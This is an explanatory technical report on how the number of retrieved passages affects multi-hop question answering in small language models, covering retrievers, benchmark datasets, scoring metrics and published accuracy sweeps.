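# How irrelevant retrieved passages affect multi-hop question answering in small language models, and why adding passages soon stops helping

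## Retrieval, readers and questions that need several facts

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using text found by a search. A search component called the retriever ranks passages from a collection such as Wikipedia by how well they match the question. The language model, called the reader, then receives the question and the top-ranked passages and writes the answer. The letter k usually denotes the number of passages the reader receives from one search. Engineers use RAG to supply facts that a model never learned in training, or that have changed since, without retraining it.

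Many questions can be answered from one passage, but a multi-hop question needs facts from several. Each fact that the system must find and link to the next is a hop. If k, the number of passages retrieved, is small, the prompt may lack one of these facts, while a large k fills the prompt with irrelevant text. Accuracy typically rises over the first few passages, then levels off and sometimes falls.

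### One question through the pipeline

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, illustrate multi-hop question answering with a question about the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics. Answering it requires three facts: the Games took place in St. Louis, St. Louis is in Missouri, and the average temperature in Missouri is 75 °F. St. Louis and Missouri, which the question doesn't name, are bridge entities, meaning that one fact supplies each of them and the next fact is about it.

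Retrieval systems split a collection into passages and index them before any question arrives. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, divided English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and put the title of the source article in front of each. In their trials, fixed-length passages worked better than natural paragraphs.

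The retriever then scores the passages against the question. The standard word-matching method is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. For a question Q and a passage D,

score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) · f · (a + 1) / (f + a · (1 − b + b · |D| / L))

The sum runs over the words t of the question, f is the number of times t occurs in D, |D| is the length of the passage and L is the average passage length in the collection. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is high for rare words. For a word that occurs in n of N passages, it is ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1). In a collection of 21 million passages, a word that occurs in a thousand of them has an IDF of about 10, and a word that occurs in a million of them about 3. The constant a limits how much repeating a word raises a passage's score, and b sets how strongly the score penalizes long passages. Karpukhin and colleagues used a = 0.9 and b = 0.4. With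 those values, ten occurrences of a word in a passage of average length add only 1.74 times as much to the score as one.

Levy and colleagues sketch nine retrieved passages for the Olympics question. Three are gold passages, each containing a fact needed for the answer. The other six are distractors, which are about similar topics but contain none of those facts. The table orders the passages by the number of content words they share with the question, counting "summers" as "summer" and "Olympic" as "Olympics".

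| Passage (in brief) | Role | Words shared with the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 Olympics hosted in St. Louis | Gold | 1904, Olympics, hosted |
| Average temperature in Missouri is 75 °F | Gold | average, temperature |
| Notable dates in July 1904 | Distractor | 1904 |
| Host of the 1906 winter games | Distractor | hosted |
| Summers in the US | Distractor | summer |
| Temperature in winter | Distractor | temperature |
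| Olympic Games medalist | Distractor | Olympics |
| St. Louis is in Missouri | Gold | none |
| The shape of Olympus | Distractor | none |

The passage giving the temperature, the last fact in the chain, shares only two words with the question, "average" and "temperature". That is enough to rank it second among nine passages, but it would not be enough in all of Wikipedia, where those words also occur in passages on the climate of other states and many cities. The word "Missouri" would single out the right passage, but the question omits it because Missouri is part of what the system has to work out. A real article on the state's climate may match even less well, since it is likely to use terms such as "humid subtropical" and "mean daily maximum". The passage that places St. Louis in Missouri shares no content word with the question.

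Dense retrieval replaces word counts with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Karpukhin and colleagues trained two networks, one for questions and one for passages, that each turn their input into 768 numbers. A passage's score is the dot product of its embedding and the question's. Passage embeddings do not depend on the question, so the system can compute them once and store them. Training raises the score of a passage that answers the question and lowers the scores of others, including a hard negative, which is a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer.

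Embeddings improve retrieval when a passage paraphrases the question. They can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage about the actor who played the "villain" Sauron. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages included one with the answer for 78.4% of questions with embeddings, against 59.1% with BM25. On SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, BM25 did better, 68.8% to 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute this partly to SQuAD's annotators, who wrote their questions with the passage in front of them and reused its words. Embeddings probably help less with a missing bridge entity than with a paraphrase. The Missouri passage would score well only if the network placed "the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics" close to "Missouri", which amounts to having learned the first two hops in advance.

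Finally, the system pastes the top k passages into the prompt along with the question, and the reader generates an answer. An ordinary prompt doesn't mark which passages are gold. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) states that a reader cannot recover if the retriever returns no text containing the answer. That holds for readers that copy their answer from a passage, as Karpukhin and colleagues' reader did. But a language model also has parametric knowledge, which is what it can answer from training alone, and most models could probably supply the link from St. Louis to Missouri without a passage.

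### Bridge questions and comparison questions

Some researchers use "hop" to mean a step between documents, while others use it to mean a step between sections of one document, as Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) note in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*. They define a reasoning chain as an ordered series of two or more gold passages in which each passage leads to the next and the last leads to the answer, and they call each step of the chain a hop.

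Only some multi-hop questions have to be solved in sequence. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) give the example of a question about when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A system must identify Thom Yorke, the bridge entity, before it can look for his birthday. A comparison question, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams, also takes two facts, but it names both people, so a single query can reach both passages.

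Bridge questions depend more on retrieval than comparison questions do. Yang and colleagues first tested an early neural reader on ten paragraphs that always included the two gold ones. It gave exactly the reference answer to 43.4% of bridge questions and 48.6% of comparison questions. They then gave it the ten paragraphs that a word-matching retriever picked from more than five million. Its score fell to 19.8% on bridge questions, but only to 43.9% on comparison questions. The reader and the number of paragraphs were the same in both tests, so most of the loss on bridge questions must come from gold paragraphs that the retriever missed.

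*Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) reports that 80% of the questions in Yang and colleagues' dataset are bridge questions and 20% are comparisons. However, the bridge label includes questions that don't require finding a bridge entity. When Yang and colleagues sorted 100 development and test questions by hand, only 42 required finding a bridge entity and then a second fact about it. Another 27 were comparisons, 15 asked for something that meets two conditions at once, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirate nicknamed "The Cobra", and six needed only one of the two paragraphs.

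### Three datasets

Three datasets recur throughout this research. All draw on Wikipedia, and all come with a fixed set of paragraphs for each question.

| Dataset | Questions | Hops | Gold paragraphs | Distractors supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 112,779 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 192,606 | 2 or 4 | 2 or 4 | 8 or 6 |
| MuSiQue | 24,814 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 18 to 16 |

To build HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of paragraphs and asked them to write questions that required both. They found the distractors by using each question as a search query.

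Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated the questions of 2WikiMultihopQA from templates and Wikidata, a database of facts stored as subject, property and object. Some questions don't name the bridge. To answer "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?", a system must first work out that it needs to find his mother. About a fifth of the questions combine a bridge with a comparison. To decide whether *La La Land* or *Tenet* has the director who was born first, a system needs a passage on each film and one on each director, which is why these questions have four gold paragraphs.

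The MuSiQue dataset was built to address a weakness in older datasets, whose multi-hop questions can sometimes be answered without linking facts. For example, a HotpotQA question may ask for the satirical novel that made the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. If the supplied paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, a model can answer without working out that the writer is Kurt Vonnegut. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) compare the probabilities of success with and without such a shortcut. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability at most pⁿ, which is 0.51 for three steps when p = 0.8. A shortcut that skips to the last step and works 60% of the time would do better, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model can link facts.

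To prevent this, Trivedi and colleagues built their questions by chaining single-hop ones. They blanked out the earlier answer in each follow-up question, tested whether trained models could still solve it, and kept only the 26.5% that the models could not solve. They also removed the intermediate answers from the query used to retrieve distractors. For the Olympics question, the query would keep the words about summer temperature and drop "Missouri", so it would tend to retrieve passages about the climates of other places. Results on MuSiQue are therefore better evidence of a model's ability to link facts than results on HotpotQA.

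MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA are still in use. *ConRAG* (2026) uses both, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests on all 2,417 answerable questions in MuSiQue's development set. Of those, 1,252 have two hops, 760 have three and 405 have four, so two-hop questions carry the most weight in an overall MuSiQue score.

Some experiments give the reader a set of paragraphs that always contains the evidence, so the score measures only reading. Others make the retriever search a large collection, and their scores measure both retrieval and reading, so they are not comparable with scores from the first kind.

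### Scoring the search and the answer

Suppose a retriever returns the nine Olympics passages in the order of the table above, and the reader gets the first five (k = 5). These include two of the three gold passages, so recall@5, the share of gold passages found, is 2/3, and precision@5, the share of retrieved passages that are gold, is 2/5. At k = 2, recall is already 2/3 and precision is 1. Raising k from 2 to 7 adds five distractors and no evidence. At k = 9, recall reaches 1 and precision falls to 1/3.

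Average recall can be high even when no question has all its evidence. If ten three-hop questions each lack one gold passage, recall is 0.67, but the complete-evidence rate, the share of questions with every gold passage in the top k, is zero. Top-k accuracy, the usual measure for single-hop search, is even less strict. Karpukhin and colleagues count a question as a success if any retrieved passage contains the answer, so the Olympics question would pass at k = 2 without the link between St. Louis and Missouri.

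Two common scores for answers are exact match (EM) and F1. EM is 1 if the answer and the reference are identical after normalisation, and 0 otherwise. Normalisation typically lowercases the text and removes punctuation and articles. F1 gives credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that are in the reference and the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. If the reference is "75 F", the answer "about 75 F" gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.8, the harmonic mean of 2/3 and 1.

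Neither score measures correctness directly. If the reference answer is "75 F", the correct answer "75 degrees Fahrenheit" gets an F1 of 0.4, while the wrong answer "60 F" gets 0.5. Lists of accepted alternative answers, which MuSiQue provides, reduce the problem. People do not score 100% either. Trivedi and colleagues measured a human F1 of 78.0% on MuSiQue.

### Small readers and the context window

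In this report, a small model has roughly 0.3 to 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Small models are appealing mostly because they cost less to run. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, and one with 70 billion needs about 140. Levy and colleagues ran their models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on workstation graphics cards and used a commercial platform for the larger ones. Small models can also store fewer facts, which is the main reason for pairing them with a retriever.

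Their results on MuSiQue indicate how much the passages contribute. Given only the question, Qwen2 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B had F1 scores of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.05. Adding only the gold passages raised these to 0.25, 0.19 and 0.50. Larger models from the same families, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, did no better without passages (0.01 to 0.02), though the prompt may partly explain such low scores.

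The context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can process at once. The instructions, question, passages and answer must all fit within it. Trivedi and colleagues kept only source paragraphs of 20 to 300 words, so twenty of them contain 400 to 6,000 words, or very roughly 500 to 8,000 tokens, and most sets will be well below the maximum. Gemma-2 9B has a window of about 8,000 tokens, and Llama-3.1 8B has one of 128,000. The passages therefore fit at the values of k used in most of these experiments, so a lack of space cannot be what stops them from helping.

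## What accuracy does as k grows

As k grows, answer accuracy rises and then levels off in some tests, rises to a peak and then falls in others, and is still rising at the largest k in the rest. Whether a test shows a steady rise partly depends on where it stopped, because accuracy that rises up to k = 5 might have levelled off by k = 10 or fallen by k = 20.

### Eight readers, the same passages

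*RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) tested eight language models with between 1 and 50 passages per question. It scored their answers by F1 on 5,600 questions from HotpotQA, 2,837 from Natural Questions and 3,837 from BioASQ, a biomedical set. With passages from ColBERT, a neural retriever, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and Claude Haiku peaked below k = 5 and then declined steadily. GPT-3.5 and two FLAN models, of 11 and 20 billion parameters, generally peaked at k = 10 or more and showed no noticeable decline after that. On BioASQ, however, the FLAN models peaked at k = 1 and then levelled off.

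For some models, the decline eliminated the benefit of retrieval. The Llama models were more accurate with passages than without them only up to about k = 5, and Claude Haiku was less accurate with passages than without them.

At each k, all eight models received the same ranked passages, so differences in retrieval cannot explain why some curves fell and others did not. Context window size does not explain it either. Claude Haiku had the largest window, 200,000 tokens, and peaked earliest. The FLAN models had the smallest, 2,000 tokens, and Hsia and colleagues cut off whatever did not fit, so a FLAN curve has to go flat once the window is full. But GPT-3.5 also levelled off, with a window of 16,000 tokens. When the researchers cut Llama 2's input from 4,000 tokens to 2,000, its scores on Wikipedia questions barely improved, so most of its decline must come from passages that fit within 2,000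 tokens.

Irrelevant text may not be the only cause of the falling curves. On the biomedical questions, Claude Haiku and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 tended to return gibberish as the number of passages grew, even when every passage was gold.

These models are now dated, and the k at which each one peaked is a poor guide to the best k for a current model. The finding that readers respond differently to a larger k has held up better. In the final version of the work, Hsia and colleagues (2025) conclude that a reader's robustness to noise mainly determines whether a larger k helps. Changing the retriever, the prompt or the reranker (a second model that reorders the retriever's results) moved the scores but did not fundamentally change these trends.

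### An earlier peak with a stronger retriever

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* that the retriever mattered more. They used Natural Questions, a single-hop set, so one good passage is usually enough to answer a question. They tested Gemma 7B, Gemma-2 9B, Mistral-Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, raising k as far as each model's context window allowed. The passages came from either BM25 or e5, a dense retriever that does much better on these questions, with a recall of 0.90 at k = 40 compared with 0.73 for BM25.

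With e5, accuracy rose for every reader and then either fell sharply or levelled off. With BM25, it mostly kept rising or fell slightly at the end. Jin and colleagues describe both patterns as an inverted U, though several of the BM25 curves barely fall within the range tested.

Gemma-2 9B was more accurate with e5 than with BM25, even though its accuracy peaked earlier with e5. Up to k = 40, its accuracy stayed above roughly 0.47 with e5 and never got much beyond 0.42 with BM25. Switching to BM25 to avoid the decline after the peak would therefore reduce accuracy more than the decline does.

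Jin and colleagues attribute the decline to hard negatives, and tested this separately by adding distractors to a single gold passage. They also note that accuracy was below recall at every k, and take this as a sign that irrelevant passages mislead the model. The gap is weak evidence for that, because a model can fail even when it is given only the right text, as Llama-3.1 8B often did in Levy and colleagues' experiments.

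### Later sweeps

*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy levelled off at about k = 10. The reader, Llama 3.1 8B, was given passages from CompactDS, a collection of 380 billion words of web pages, books, academic papers and other text. Most of the gain came from the first three passages, as the average score rose from 48.3 without retrieval to 54.1 at k = 3 and 55.1 at k = 10. The questions came from exams and mathematics competitions, so the result bears only indirectly on multi-hop questions.

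On two of the five benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH, accuracy fell substantially after k = 10. Lyu and colleagues traced the fall to blank outputs, which the model began to produce when it received more passages. Accuracy scores don't distinguish blank outputs from wrong answers copied out of a distractor, though the two faults may need different remedies.

*LADDER* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) varied k on two multi-hop datasets. Its reader, Dream-7B, is a diffusion language model, which drafts the whole answer at once and refines it over many steps instead of writing it word by word. When a new name appears in the draft, the system searches again and puts the new top k passages in the prompt. It does this about twice per question on 2WikiMultihopQA and more than four times on MuSiQue, so k is the number of passages in the prompt at one time, not the total retrieved.

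| k | 2Wiki EM | 2Wiki F1 | 2Wiki recall | MuSiQue EM | MuSiQue F1 | MuSiQue recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.0 | 64.6 | 80.1 | 15.0 | 25.1 | 37.2 |
| 7 | 67.4 | 73.5 | 86.9 | 18.8 | 30.7 | 41.4 |
| 10 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 92.1 | 19.0 | 28.8 | 41.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 75.7 | 93.9 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 47.2 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, both answer scores peak at k = 10, although recall keeps rising. On MuSiQue, both are highest at k = 15. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra passages can help more on MuSiQue, where the chains are longer and more of the evidence is still missing. They describe both MuSiQue scores as rising throughout, but F1 drops by almost two points between k = 7 and k = 10.

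The contrast between the two datasets may be partly chance. The EM scores at k = 5, 10 and 15 are all whole numbers, while those at k = 7 match the main results, which come from 1,000 questions per dataset. The most likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues tested the other values of k on only about 100 questions. If so, the fall from 73 to 71 is a net loss of two questions, and the rise from 19 to 23 is a net gain of four. With 100 questions, a score near 72% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 4.5 points.

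Other systems that search several times per question do best at smaller values of k. With Qwen2.5 3B as the reader, *APEX-Searcher* (2026) reports that accuracy on all four benchmarks rose as the number of documents increased from one to three, then levelled off or fell. In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), accuracy starts to fall at k = 4. By contrast, *PRO-Step* (2026) reports an average gain of 6.4 F1 points from k = 1 to k = 3 and further gains at k = 5, the largest value tested. Each search retrieves its own passages, so at k = 3 these systems can retrieve many more than three passages per question.

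### Separating gain from harm

The score at a given k averages over questions whose evidence is all in the prompt and questions for which some of it is missing. The following identity separates the two groups. It is for explanation only, and the numbers used with it below are invented.

A(k) = C(k) · u(k) + (1 − C(k)) · v(k)

A is overall accuracy. C is the complete-evidence rate, which *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) calls "Perfect Recall". The reader's accuracy is u on the questions with complete evidence and v on the rest. Usually v is above zero, because the reader can answer some questions from parametric knowledge or guess well from partial evidence.

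In a single search, C can never fall as k grows, because the top ten passages include the top five. Both u and v can fall. Suppose they behave as follows:

| k | C | u | v | C · u | (1 − C) · v | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.090 | 0.370 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.390 | 0.056 | 0.446 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.420 | 0.036 | 0.456 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.413 | 0.025 | 0.438 |

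Accuracy rises by only 0.010 between k = 5 and k = 10, although the evidence becomes complete for another tenth of the questions. If u and v had stayed at their k = 5 values, the additional complete evidence would have raised accuracy by 0.10 × (0.65 − 0.14) = 0.051. The declines in u and v reduced that gain by 0.041.

Suppose that for a different system C stays at 0.60 from k = 5 onward, while u and v stay at 0.65 and 0.14. Accuracy is then 0.446 at both k = 5 and k = 10, because the extra passages neither help nor hurt. The two systems' curves differ by one point at k = 10, which is too small a gap for most experiments to detect. Filtering out distractors could help the first system considerably. If its u and v had stayed at their k = 2 values, its accuracy at k = 20 would be 0.563 instead of 0.438. A filter would not help the second system, which needs a search that finds the missing passages.

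Measuring C, u and v at each k would do much to distinguish the two cases, but a fall in u would not prove that the added passages do harm, because u covers more questions as k grows. The questions with complete evidence at k = 2 are the ones whose passages are easy to find, and they may also be easier to answer. In the example, suppose the reader correctly answers 70% of those questions at every k, and 55% of the ones whose evidence becomes complete between k = 2 and k = 5. Then u falls from 0.70 to 0.65 even though the added passages have not reduced accuracy on either group.

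The product C · u, the share of all questions that the reader answers correctly with complete evidence, is a better test. A question with complete evidence keeps it at every larger k, so this share can fall only if the reader gets some questions wrong that it previously got right. In the table, the share rises up to k = 10 and then falls from 0.420 to 0.413. Differences in question difficulty could therefore explain the decline in u up to k = 10, but not all of the decline after that. Similarly, a fall in A means that the reader has lost more questions than it has gained, while a flat stretch could mean that it has lost none or that gains have offset many losses.

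### Evidence that gains and losses cancel

Hsia and colleagues avoided the problem of changing questions with a separate comparison. They took the HotpotQA questions for which the top k contained every gold passage, and tested each reader with the full top k, with the gold passages alone, and with no passages. Every reader did worse as irrelevant passages accumulated. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 dropped below its no-passage score at about k = 25, and Claude Haiku did so between k = 5 and k = 10. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 stayed above its no-passage score until beyond k = 50. These readers had all the evidence, so the irrelevant passages must have caused at least part of their decline in u.

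When the top k contained no gold passage, almost every model did worse than with no passages. These questions are a narrower group than the one used for v, which also includes questions with only part of their evidence in the top k. The prompt instructed the models to answer from the context, which probably made it harder for them to use what they had learned in training. The FLAN models improved even with these passages, perhaps because a passage can contain useful clues without being marked as gold.

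Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, examined how individual answers change as k grows. They tested 11 models, including Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions each from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and ASQA, whose answers combine information from several sources. They varied the number of passages from 5 to 100. For every question and every k above the smallest, they checked whether the answer was at least as good as the answers at all smaller values of k. Every model passed this check more than 80% of the time, which Cao and colleagues consider surprisingly robust.

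The figure looks better than it is because it counts questions that a model gets wrong at every k as passes. Only questions that the model answered correctly at some smaller k can fail. If a model answers only half the questions correctly at one or more values of k, a 10% failure rate overall is a 20% failure rate among those questions. Cao and colleagues report that models improved on some questions while getting worse on others, which kept them from getting the full benefit of retrieval.

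### Why the best k varies

When k rises to a larger value k′, accuracy changes by

(C′ − C)(u − v) + C′(u′ − u) + (1 − C′)(v′ − v)

where the primes mark values at k′. The first term is the gain from questions whose evidence has just become complete. The other two terms are usually losses. Adding passages pays as long as the gain is larger, and where that stops depends on the dataset, the retriever and the reader.

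The effect of a larger k depends on the dataset, because retrieving every gold passage is harder on some datasets than on others. *DualView* (2026) reports results for one small reranker, Qwen3-0.6B. Its top four passages included all the gold ones for 84.7% of HotpotQA questions, 65.7% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 61.6% of MuSiQue questions. Average recall varied much less, at 92.2%, 85.2% and 84.7%. A question with four gold passages can be complete at k = 4 only if all four retrieved passages are gold, so datasets with longer chains have more to gain from a larger k. The *LADDER* results fit this, if the differences are real. Raising k from 10 to 15 added 1.8 points of recall on 2WikiMultihopQA, where EM fell, and 5.7 points on MuSiQue, where EM rose.

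A stronger retriever finds most of the evidence early, so later passages add little to offset the harm from distractors, and accuracy peaks sooner and falls faster. This could produce the pattern that Jin and colleagues found with e5 even if e5's distractors were no more misleading than BM25's. Their sweep over k cannot separate this explanation from the one that e5's distractors are more misleading, which is why their controlled test matters.

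A retriever with higher recall may also help less than expected on multi-hop questions. In tests by Hsia and colleagues, ColBERT's recall on Natural Questions was about 19 points higher than BM25's, and the readers' average F1 at k = 5 was 9 points higher. On HotpotQA, recall was 15 points higher but F1 was only 4 points higher. They conclude that the difficulty lies more in the reader's ability to combine facts. Recall also counts partial evidence, so C may have risen by less than 15 points, which may explain part of the smaller gain in F1.

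For a given dataset, retriever and k, C is the same for every reader, so differences between readers must come from u and v. Llama 3 scored higher than Llama 2 without passages but fell behind it as k grew, so a newer or more knowledgeable model does not always have a later peak. However, in experiments by Jin and colleagues, the readers that declined with e5 mostly kept improving with BM25, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the reader alone determines the trend.

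### Small differences near a peak

Many sweeps use too few questions to locate a peak exactly. If a reader answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 45% accuracy, this is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 questions and 2.2 points for the 500 HotpotQA questions that Cao and colleagues used. A thousand questions per dataset is a common sample size, used in *LADDER* and in *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026), which runs plain retrieval at k = 3, 5 and 10 as a baseline.

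Because researchers usually test every k on the same questions, they can judge a gain better by counting the questions whose answers change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 questions, going from k = 5 to k = 10 adds ten correct answers. If 60 questions went from wrong to right and 50 went from right to wrong, the standard error of the difference is about √110, or 10.5 questions, so the gain could easily be due to chance. If ten questions improved and none got worse, the standard error is about three questions and the gain is probably real. These counts would also show whether gains and losses were cancelling out, which can't be seen from average accuracy.

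Results for small subgroups are especially unstable. When Lyu and colleagues raised k from 3 to 10, accuracy on GPQA's biology questions rose from 39.7% to 47.4%, while accuracy on its physics questions fell from 33.2% to 29.4%. GPQA has only 448 questions across biology, physics and chemistry, so these results are weak evidence that biology needs more passages than physics.

Picking the k with the highest score also introduces a bias, since the winner of several noisy comparisons has probably benefited from chance. Choosing k by answer accuracy on a separate set of development questions avoids this. The complete-evidence rate, which *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* uses to tune its retrieval settings, would not work for choosing k, because in a single search it never falls as k grows. If two values of k score about the same, the smaller is preferable because it is faster. In the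 *LADDER* experiments, going from 7 passages to 15 raised the time per question from 1.9 to 3.6 seconds on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 4.0 to 7.6 seconds on MuSiQue.

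## Why the useful evidence runs out

Accuracy can level off even if irrelevant passages do not harm the reader. A larger k adds evidence only when it brings in a passage that a question still lacks, and the retriever often ranks such passages very low or cannot match them to the question at all.

### One gold passage or all of them

Retrievers usually find part of the evidence for a multi-hop question quickly. *Multi-Hop Paragraph Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Feldman and El-Yaniv, 2019) tested a word-matching retriever on HotpotQA. Its top 32 results included at least one of the two gold paragraphs for more than 90% of questions, but included both much less often.

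If a retriever finds each gold passage with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it finds all of them for 64% of two-hop questions (0.8²), 51% of three-hop questions (0.8³) and 41% of four-hop questions (0.8⁴), although recall is 80% in every case. To find all the gold passages for 80% of four-hop questions, it would have to find each one about 95% of the time.

*QueryFlow* (2026) reports recall and the complete-evidence rate for ten retrievers. On HotpotQA, ColBERTv2, a later version of ColBERT, had a recall of 86.8% and a complete-evidence rate of 74.3% at k = 10. Each question has two gold passages, so these figures imply that ColBERTv2 found both for 74.3% of questions, exactly one for 24.9% and neither for 0.8%. Nearly all the questions with incomplete evidence were therefore missing only one gold passage. These tests used collections of about 3,000 to 12,000 documents, and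 the rates would probably be lower on all of Wikipedia.

The two measures can also rank retrievers differently. The table shows MuSiQue results for the six retrievers with the highest complete-evidence rates. The reader was Qwen3.5-9B, and a language model judged its answers. HyDE uses a language model to write a hypothetical answer, then searches with that answer. ColBERTv2 compares the question with the text directly, and the other four use graphs of the entities mentioned in the documents.

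| Retriever | Recall@10 | Complete evidence at k = 10 | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *QueryFlow* | 61.6% | 37.8% | 43.9% |
| GFM-RAG | 57.0% | 31.8% | 32.0% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 64.4% | 31.1% | 29.1% |
| HyDE | 63.2% | 31.0% | 28.8% |
| LightRAG | 57.4% | 24.2% | 23.2% |
| ColBERTv2 | 56.6% | 22.3% | 23.7% |

HippoRAG 2 has the highest recall but only the third-highest accuracy. Apart from a near-tie at the bottom, the six systems rank in the same order by accuracy as by complete-evidence rate. They differ in many ways, so this doesn't prove that complete evidence causes the higher accuracy, but we would expect this pattern if most questions need every supporting passage.

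How much a missing passage hurts answers also depends on the type of question. In *SHREK*, Syahfaril, Doan and Joshi (2026) compared their graph-based retriever with published results for HippoRAG 2. On Natural Questions, a single-hop set, their retriever's recall@5 was 13.2 points lower, but answer F1 was only 0.6 points lower. On 2WikiMultihopQA, recall@5 was 9.5 points lower and F1 was 9.7 points lower. The researchers suggest that the reader can often answer a Natural Questions item without its gold passage, whereas the passages missing on 2WikiMultihopQA were second hops.

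### Passages that the question does not describe

The calculation above assumes that all gold passages are equally easy to find. In practice, the later ones tend to be harder to find because they are about a bridge entity that the question doesn't name, such as Missouri in the Olympics question.

Bacellar (2026), in *Calibrated Fusion for Heterogeneous Graph-Vector Retrieval in Multi-Hop QA*, measured how often a retriever finds the last passage of the chain. NV-Embed-v2, a strong embedding model with 7 billion parameters, ranked that passage in the top 10 for 69.1% of 514 MuSiQue questions. On the full set of 1,000 questions, recall@5 was 77.9% for two-hop questions, 68.9% for three-hop questions and 46.2% for four-hop questions. Part of that decline is due to the cutoff, since all four gold passages for a four-hop question must fit in the top five.

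Word matching can't retrieve some passages at any practical k. BM25 scores a passage zero if it shares no words with the query, so every passage containing even one query word ranks above it. *SAG2* (2026) describes a BM25 system that expands its query with terms from passages it has already found. On some four-hop MuSiQue questions, the last gold passage still never became a candidate, and 88.1% of those missed passages contained none of the twenty search terms. With dense retrieval, a large enough k would reach any passage, but possibly only after hundreds of others.

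The gain from each added document therefore shrinks quickly. The table shows results for *QueryFlow*'s own retriever, averaged over four datasets.

| k | Complete-evidence rate | Gain per added document |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52.0% | |
| 5 | 62.6% | 5.3 points |
| 10 | 70.4% | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 75.3% | 0.5 points |
| 30 | 77.8% | 0.3 points |

Going from 20 to 30 documents completes the evidence for only about one question in 40. The other 39 also get ten more documents, but their evidence was either already complete or is still incomplete.

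How soon the useful evidence runs out depends on the dataset. Raising k from 10 to 30 increased ColBERTv2's complete-evidence rate only from 42.2% to 49.1% on 2WikiMultihopQA, but from 22.3% to 37.2% on MuSiQue. Because retrieval on MuSiQue still found useful evidence beyond k = 10, a lack of new evidence would not explain a flat accuracy curve over that range.

The missing 2WikiMultihopQA passages were in the collection. *QueryFlow*'s retriever, which follows links between entities, found all the evidence for 87.6% of the questions at k = 10. It had been trained on examples from the same dataset, so the links may not explain the whole gain. *Lit3R* (2026) reports a similar gain on scientific literature. For questions that need several papers, recall@50 was 0.647 when the system ranked papers against the question alone, and 0.940 when it also looked for papers related to the ones it had found.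 A second search that names the bridge entity also uses what has been found to look for the rest.

### Missing passages and missing facts

A system that searches separately for each hop can still lack the facts it needs. Mo, Mo and Zhu examined such a system on MuSiQue in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (September 2026). At each step, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a sub-question, BM25 returned three passages for it, and the system kept every passage it retrieved. A language model then judged whether the accumulated passages were enough to answer MuSiQue's own sub-question for that hop. Its judgments matched human labels in 92% of 200 cases.

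Only 49.1% of the 6,404 hops were answerable. The share fell from 68.5% at the first hop to 43.7% at the second, 30.7% at the third and 18.5% at the fourth. Errors can accumulate, because a system that gets the bridge entity wrong will search for the wrong thing next. Some of the decline may also reflect harder questions, since every question has a first hop but only the 405 four-hop questions have a fourth.

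Mo and colleagues report that the gold passage was missing at 30.7% of hops, and that at another 27.3% the system had the passage but it lacked the fact. They conclude that even a perfect retriever would leave nearly half of the failures unresolved. But they also state that missing facts account for about 9% of hops at every depth, which is inconsistent with an overall rate of 27.3%.

The two figures are counted differently. The headline split is based on whether the gold passage is among the accumulated passages, while the other count is based on whether the retriever found it at the hop in question.

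| Outcome | Accumulated passages | Hop by hop |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage missing | 1,962 (30.7%) | 3,129 (48.9%) |
| Gold passage found, fact missing | 1,749 (27.3%) | 598 (9.3%) |
| Gold passage found, fact present | 2,690 (42.0%) | 2,677 (41.8%) |

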